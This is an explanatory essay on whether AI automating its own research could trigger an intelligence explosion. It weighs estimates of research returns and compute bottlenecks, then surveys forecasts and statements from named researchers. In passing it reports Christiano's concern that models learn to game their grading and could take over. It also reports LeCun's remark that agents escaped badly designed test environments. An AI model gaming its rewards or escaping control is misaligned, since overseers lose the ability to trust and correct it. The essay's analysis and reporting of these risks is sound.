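To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across the three areas, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

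This calculation depends on the individual values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as well as their ratio, and the individual values are much less certain. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic, and hope only that the ratio is more reliable than the individual values. If we keep the same $r$ but lower $\lambda$, we get the following results.

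| $\lambda$ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | How much better software is by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 17 months | about 370 times |
| 1 | 23 months | about 3,900 times |
| 0.5 | 44 months | about 15 million times |

The last column matters because $r$ has to stay at its present level throughout the improvement. It is more plausible that software can improve 370-fold before good ideas run low than 15-million-fold. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers begin work. The 18-month figure is best read as an illustration of how fast the loop could run under favourable assumptions.

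### Computing power for experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The derivation above left this out by making research effort proportional to the number of AI researchers.

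If effort instead depends on both labour and computing power, with computing power given two thirds of the weight, eight times as much labour on the same chips would only double research effort, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this assumption divides their estimates of $r$ by three, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even the top of the language-model interval falls from 3.21 to 1.07, barely above 1. Chan and colleagues quote the estimates without this adjustment and treat computing power as a separate uncertainty, so readers who see only the range of 1.2 to 1.9 may think the case for acceleration is stronger than it is.

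The adjustment assumes a moderate bottleneck. How severe the bottleneck is depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully or choosing them better. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that the original condition, $r > 1$, still decides the outcome. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the adjusted condition applies. If $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed computing power eventually limits progress however many AI researchers there are.

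*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If the companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, that suggests they could easily substitute computing power for employees. The resulting estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which would mean that computing power is not a bottleneck.

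But companies may have bought more chips because their experiments had grown. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help, since it reduces the computing power an experiment needs but also increases the effective size of the frontier models that experiments have to match.

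The two answers are about as far apart as they could be, and the data are too weak to show which is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A different ratio would not affect the results if it stayed constant, but one that changed over the decade would, and the analysis of near-frontier experiments is especially vulnerable to such a change.

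Even a true bottleneck would allow some acceleration. If computing power has a weight of two thirds and $\sigma$ is 0.5, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most 1.5. If $\sigma$ is 0.83, the limit is about 7.2. In the second case, a company could make several years of progress in one year before the shortage of chips stopped any further speed-up.

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve the extrapolations. If AI gets good at extrapolating this way, Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic result becomes the relevant one.

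### Where past progress came from

Estimates of $r$ also depend on computing power because researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually credit better algorithms with whatever improvement the growth of computing power doesn't explain. This method works only if an algorithmic improvement is equally useful at every scale.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this assumption fails. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the Gundlach team's estimate that algorithms for pretraining had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. For example, the Transformer has a large advantage over older designs when developers train with a lot of computing power, but only a small one when they don't.

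Some of what looks like software progress therefore happened because companies kept buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model in which an algorithmic advance helps only if the company has enough computing power to use it. In that model, AI researchers could invent far better algorithms and get nothing from them until the company built more data centres.

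Real algorithms are not so extreme, and a company at the frontier would keep the computing power it already had, but the error could still be large. If algorithms improved only at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year once computing power stopped growing, $r$ would fall by 56%, taking the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.84. Chan and colleagues accept that growth in computing power has probably biased the estimates upwards, but they also list omissions that could bias them downwards, such as improvements that developers make after pretraining.

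### Data and tasks that resist automation

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress, probably from about 2028. Developers have partly avoided this problem in subjects such as programming, where a computer can check a model's attempts. The same method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and quickly test whether the result is better.

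Some researchers think most past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. That would not necessarily prevent an explosion, because, as Ho and Whitfill note, AI could itself filter data, produce more varied problems and build training environments. Slow feedback in subjects such as biology is a bigger difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin in a narrow set of abilities, such as optimising algorithms, than in everything at once. Chalmers worried that an explosion could be confined in this way to abilities of no wider interest, although an AI that became very good at optimisation might also discover methods that spread its gains to other subjects.

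AI may also be unable to speed up some parts of research, which would create the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI exhausts the easy gains and progress slows until AI can help with the remaining parts.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that bottlenecks of this kind need not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. Their model covers hardware research as well as software, and adds up several feedback loops. Better AI improves software, and it also earns money that buys more chips. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, and so would an economic loop of 0.4, but together they exceed 1 and sustain an acceleration. The economic loop is slower than the software loop because it involves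 factories and power stations. Chan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but note that nobody has data on which tasks those are.

Tadepalli found a way to estimate the speed of automation and, in doing so, a problem with the usual definition of $r$. The standard model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, so Tadepalli separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need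 humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

To measure capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in its tests. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimated returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is lower, at 1.07, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

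Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the model's inputs from the ranges in published research, and 49% produced an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much existing studies disagree. The speed of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

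The favourable result for capability deserves less trust than the result for efficiency, because it assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to struggle with recognising good ideas. An expert can sometimes do that in a few minutes, so a model with a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily be able to do it. Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so a combination that passes both tests could still be limited by a shortage of it.

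### Training runs and parallel work

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. The loop could keep up that pace only if most improvements did not require training a new model from scratch. Developers can improve an existing model with further training or better tools, though it is unclear how far this can go. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that algorithmic advances, which have made training runs and experiments more efficient, could also make them progressively shorter.

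Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why the length of a cycle also matters. The equation behind $r$ treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement joined the research workforce at once. If a new model instead takes over the research every three months, with Chan and colleagues' values for everything else, the tenfold speed-up takes a little over two years instead of 17 months. Each generation still improves by more than the last, so the wait between models delays the speed-up but doesn't prevent it.

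Ord thinks that cycles will probably shorten for a while and then reach a minimum. In that case, growth during an explosion would start at its human-driven rate and accelerate as machines took over and cycles got shorter. It would then settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally level off as software approached some limit. The acceleration could therefore end well before the equations predict. Ord also thinks it could be dangerous without being especially dramatic, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

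Ord also notes that models like Chan and colleagues' describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because the machines could make themselves smarter whenever that was more useful than making themselves cheaper. Tadepalli's point about Radford suggests instead that more labour of the same quality may achieve less than the equation implies.

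Adding researchers who work in parallel can speed up research only so much. In the standard equation, infinitely many researchers make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill reply that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for whole economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a few years means extrapolating far beyond anything anyone has tested.

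### How close current AI is to the threshold

Calculations of $r$ usually assume full automation, but the loop could become self-sustaining earlier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the returns to research effort at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. On these figures, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

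To find the actual gain, they used the Anthropic staff survey in which researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research.

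That puts AI below the threshold, but this conclusion is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year. If progress was tenfold and research inputs still only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. Ord warns more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the loop can change later.

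### Experiments that would settle more

The case for a software-driven explosion relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that labour can replace most of the computing power now spent on experiments. The second is that the returns measured while companies were buying ever more chips would persist if they stopped adding chips. More historical data of the same kind won't test either assumption. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they improve software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI agents instead of extra people to save money.

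An experiment could help estimate $\sigma$, because different values would produce clearly different results. Suppose a company gave some teams ten times as much research labour, in the form of agents, but no additional computing power. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, research effort should rise about 3.2-fold if Whitfill and Wu's optimistic estimate of $\sigma$ is right, about 2.2-fold if $\sigma$ is 1, about 1.4-fold if it is 0.5, and hardly at all if it is near zero. The company would need many teams, because luck has such a large effect on research results.

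It would also have to check whether the new algorithms work at full scale. If improvements that agents find in small experiments carry over to the largest models, both of the main assumptions become much more plausible. If they don't, teams with cheap labour and few chips would look productive in the short run while contributing little to the next leading model. That test requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper first step, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

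## What named researchers say for and against

Nobody has yet run the experiments that would measure how much automated research speeds itself up, but many researchers have said publicly what they expect. Some of the loudest warnings come from people at the companies automating their own research.

### Two signed statements

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It says it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", but sees "a real risk" that capabilities would rapidly outgrow people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories asked the US government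 to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The wording commits a signer to very little. Its claim about automation describes what the companies believe, so a signer doesn't have to agree with them. "Close" and "real risk" have no numbers, so a researcher who thought an intelligence explosion was 5% likely could sign as sincerely as one who thought it was 90% likely.

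The signers' personal comments differ in this way. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more mildly of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they didn't want a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

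The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a much stronger measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but so did politicians and celebrities, which means the total number of signatures isn't a count of researchers. The statement also doesn't mention self-improvement, so people who expected a slow takeoff could sign it. *Pacing the Frontier* is the better evidence here because it concerns automated research and its signers work at the companies doing it.

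### Researchers who expect rapid self-improvement soon

None of the 80 AAAI Fellows who answered Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, including Hinton, expected superintelligence within ten years. In September 2026 Hinton co-wrote the paper on automated research with Chan and colleagues. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, quotes their warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close", and adds that they consider an explosion far from certain. In November Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected, according to Forbes Australia's "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..." (November 2026).

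Pachocki, who also co-wrote that paper, sees OpenAI's unpublished results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* he suggested that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The comparison is suggestive, but testing a pretraining idea may take a large experiment, whereas a proof checker can confirm a theorem with little computation. In a September blog post, "An Alien Mind", he also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

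In September, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November he was predicting very rapid progress very soon, saying AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calling for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

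A forecast of AI takeover depends on how fast AI advances and how powerful AI would behave. On behavior, Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Someone who agreed with him about speed but trusted the training more could give takeover a much lower probability, so readers can't infer the probability of an intelligence explosion from his warnings.

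On a podcast with two other researchers, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, Schulman estimated when three milestones would be reached. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert used GPT-6 Astra to summarise all three researchers' answers in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026; "RSI" means recursive self-improvement). Their times are counted from the date of the interview.

| | AI that does a month of ordinary office work | AI researchers ten times as productive | AI better than top experts at all computer work |
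|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | about 1 year, with uneven abilities | about 2 years | 3–4 years |
| Millidge | about 3 years | finds Schulman's 2 years plausible | about 5 years in areas that companies focus on |
| O'Neill | 1–2 years | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |

O'Neill and Schulman expect AI to take over office work at about the same time, but O'Neill expects the tenfold gain in research years later than Schulman does, because researchers would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next. A researcher's forecast of when AI will do ordinary jobs is therefore a poor guide to what they expect from self-improvement.

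Several people changed their minds in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer rather than a researcher, had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, because METR largely confirmed what the companies had already said. These changes of mind shouldn't count as separate evidence. If the doubling turns out to be a delayed gain from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggested, everyone who relied on it will have changed their forecasts too much.

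### Researchers who doubt it or expect slow effects

Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that agents had escaped from test environments because people designed those environments badly. On the speed of progress, he argued in Seoul on 12 October that AI advances gradually across many fields, so a vastly superior machine cannot suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that present AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development.

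The exception probably reflects this year's results. It matters because AI research is largely mathematics and software, so a feedback loop could begin there even if AI stayed poor at everything else. LeCun still objects that AI trained on recorded information doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and he argues that machines need a new kind of system that predicts what will happen next. If he's right, a software feedback loop might produce AI that programs very well but lacks general intelligence, though it could also help researchers find the new system.

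Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied AI and human cognition for four decades, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers often mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence. She also argued that things people find easy can be the hardest for machines. The mathematical results of 2026 fit her second point, since AI solved famous problems before it could do many ordinary physical jobs. Her first point is a reason not to treat those results as proof that AGI is near, though it doesn't address whether AI could speed up AI research. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) says she has mixed feelings about an AI test she used to like. That interview appeared in March, before the Navier–Stokes result, so we can't tell from it whether the result changed her views.

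In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

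In September 2026 Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads. He argued that people were confusing six different things, each of which can happen without the next: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

His main evidence comes from software companies. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they release products only moderately faster. He expects something similar in research. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify, but they will still have to do the work between tasks that nobody can specify. He also points out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures while individual researchers have become more productive. AI could worsen this slowdown if everyone uses similar models and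 ends up with similar ideas.

Narayanan doesn't base his argument on the weaknesses his own team found in AI agents, because AI may soon overcome them, so this year's successes at hard tasks barely affect it. METR's later finding is relevant because it suggests that automation has already sped up progress at one company. But a doubling is still compatible with his prediction that automating every task would bring no sudden jump. He agrees with the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* on one important point. He thinks people could lose control if the loop runs without them, and that governments should regulate it rather than limit computing power.

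Lambert is between the two camps. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps sustain progress as costs rise but doesn't make it explode. In his view, too little of the research can be automated, extra agents working in parallel add less and less, and chips and company politics limit what anyone can build. He also doubts that companies preparing to go public can keep devoting the same proportion of their growing computing power to research. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not forming hypotheses. He would change his mind if AI made a breakthrough that required imagination.

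Lambert quotes a similar forecast from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expects no superintelligence within eight years but thinks progress will be so fast that people who predicted superintelligence will seem to have been right. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the best sceptical arguments all take this form, challenging the speed and scale of what believers expect but not the direction.

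Other sceptics object to the concept of superintelligence itself. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls it "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). Bryson suggests in *AI will not "launch" again* (2026) that superintelligence, if it means anything, has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing, which resembles Chollet's point about civilisation. These are fair objections to the idea that one machine will suddenly become superintelligent, but they are weaker against the claim that AI research could run ten times as fast, because that claim doesn't depend on the term.

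### Kokotajlo and Erdil: different odds, similar conclusions

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. In November 2026 they discussed whether better AI, with a fixed stock of chips, could speed up its own development enough to make ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

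Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that. Erdil accepts that the loop could work this way but thinks there is too little evidence to be confident it would continue through many rounds of improvement. This is the same dispute about returns to research effort, which the available estimates don't settle.

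Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest. Patel describes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence next year, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But it wouldn't take much evidence to bring Erdil to even odds on an intelligence explosion. If he starts at 20%, he needs evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. If he starts at 10%, it has to be nine times as likely. Another clear acceleration in 2027 might be enough.

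They also agree that both probabilities are high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed. They disagree about whether to pause now, because Erdil thinks it is too early. They also disagree about how well the good behaviour of current AI predicts that of much more powerful systems.

Erdil has changed his view considerably since 2025, when he told Patel that AGI was about three decades away and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. Kokotajlo's forecasting record also deserves some weight. Williams notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, whereas superforecasters in 2022 gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. But neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil has a record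 of predicting whether AI will speed up its own progress, which is different from predicting what AI can do.

### The routes and limits in *From AGI to ASI*

Fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind wrote *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026). They include Shane Legg, who co-founded the company, and Allan Dafoe, who had replied to Etzioni in 2016. The paper defines AGI as a system at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Its standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

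They describe four routes from one to the other, which could operate together:

- developers keep scaling up AGI;
- researchers find a new kind of AI;
- large groups of AI systems together become superintelligent;
- AI recursively improves itself.

An intelligence explosion is therefore only one way to reach superintelligence, and someone who rejects it could still expect to get there by another.

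The authors estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied and rounded down, these give tenfold growth a year in effective computing power, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. How fast capability would grow as a result is uncertain. It would grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective computing power, but only at a steady rate if each equal gain took ten times as much computing power as the last. Recursive self-improvement could in principle make growth faster than exponential, though the authors call it a strong assumption that such growth would last. They expect obstacles to slow it eventually but say nobody knows when.

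They also explain why early measurements are unlikely to show whether AI's help will outpace the rising difficulty of research. If AI made research 30% more productive each year while problems became 25% harder, research would be only 4% faster after one year, which would be easy to miss, but more than twice as fast after twenty years. If the two rates were reversed, it would be less than half as fast after twenty years.

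One of their predictions does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so many sceptics could accept it. If the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Work that only the richest companies can now afford, such as the search for the Navier–Stokes proof, would become widely available even if the best models stopped improving. On self-improvement, the authors conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

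### What people stand to gain

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's study, and redacted part of it, shortly before a stock-market flotation meant to value the company at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic could help justify that valuation by seeming close to automated research. Jordan is also suspicious of employees who resign in protest, because they get attention and keep their stock options.

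Sceptics also have a stake in their views. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is a bet that language models are not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor named their newsletter after their thesis and plan to publish a book on it in 2027. Lambert points to a social influence as well, arguing that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every worry about AI.

These motives are reasons to give less weight to claims anyone makes without evidence. They don't show that a claim is false, because Anthropic would want investors to believe in rapid progress, and LeCun would want them to doubt language models, whether or not rapid progress was happening.

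Some warnings are also hard to explain as marketing. LeCun himself calls talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Two months before the planned stock market listing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, Axios reported. The New York politician Alex Bores makes the stronger complaint that technology companies call for regulation while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Those efforts are a good reason to doubt how much regulation OpenAI wants, but they aren't evidence about how fast its research is going.
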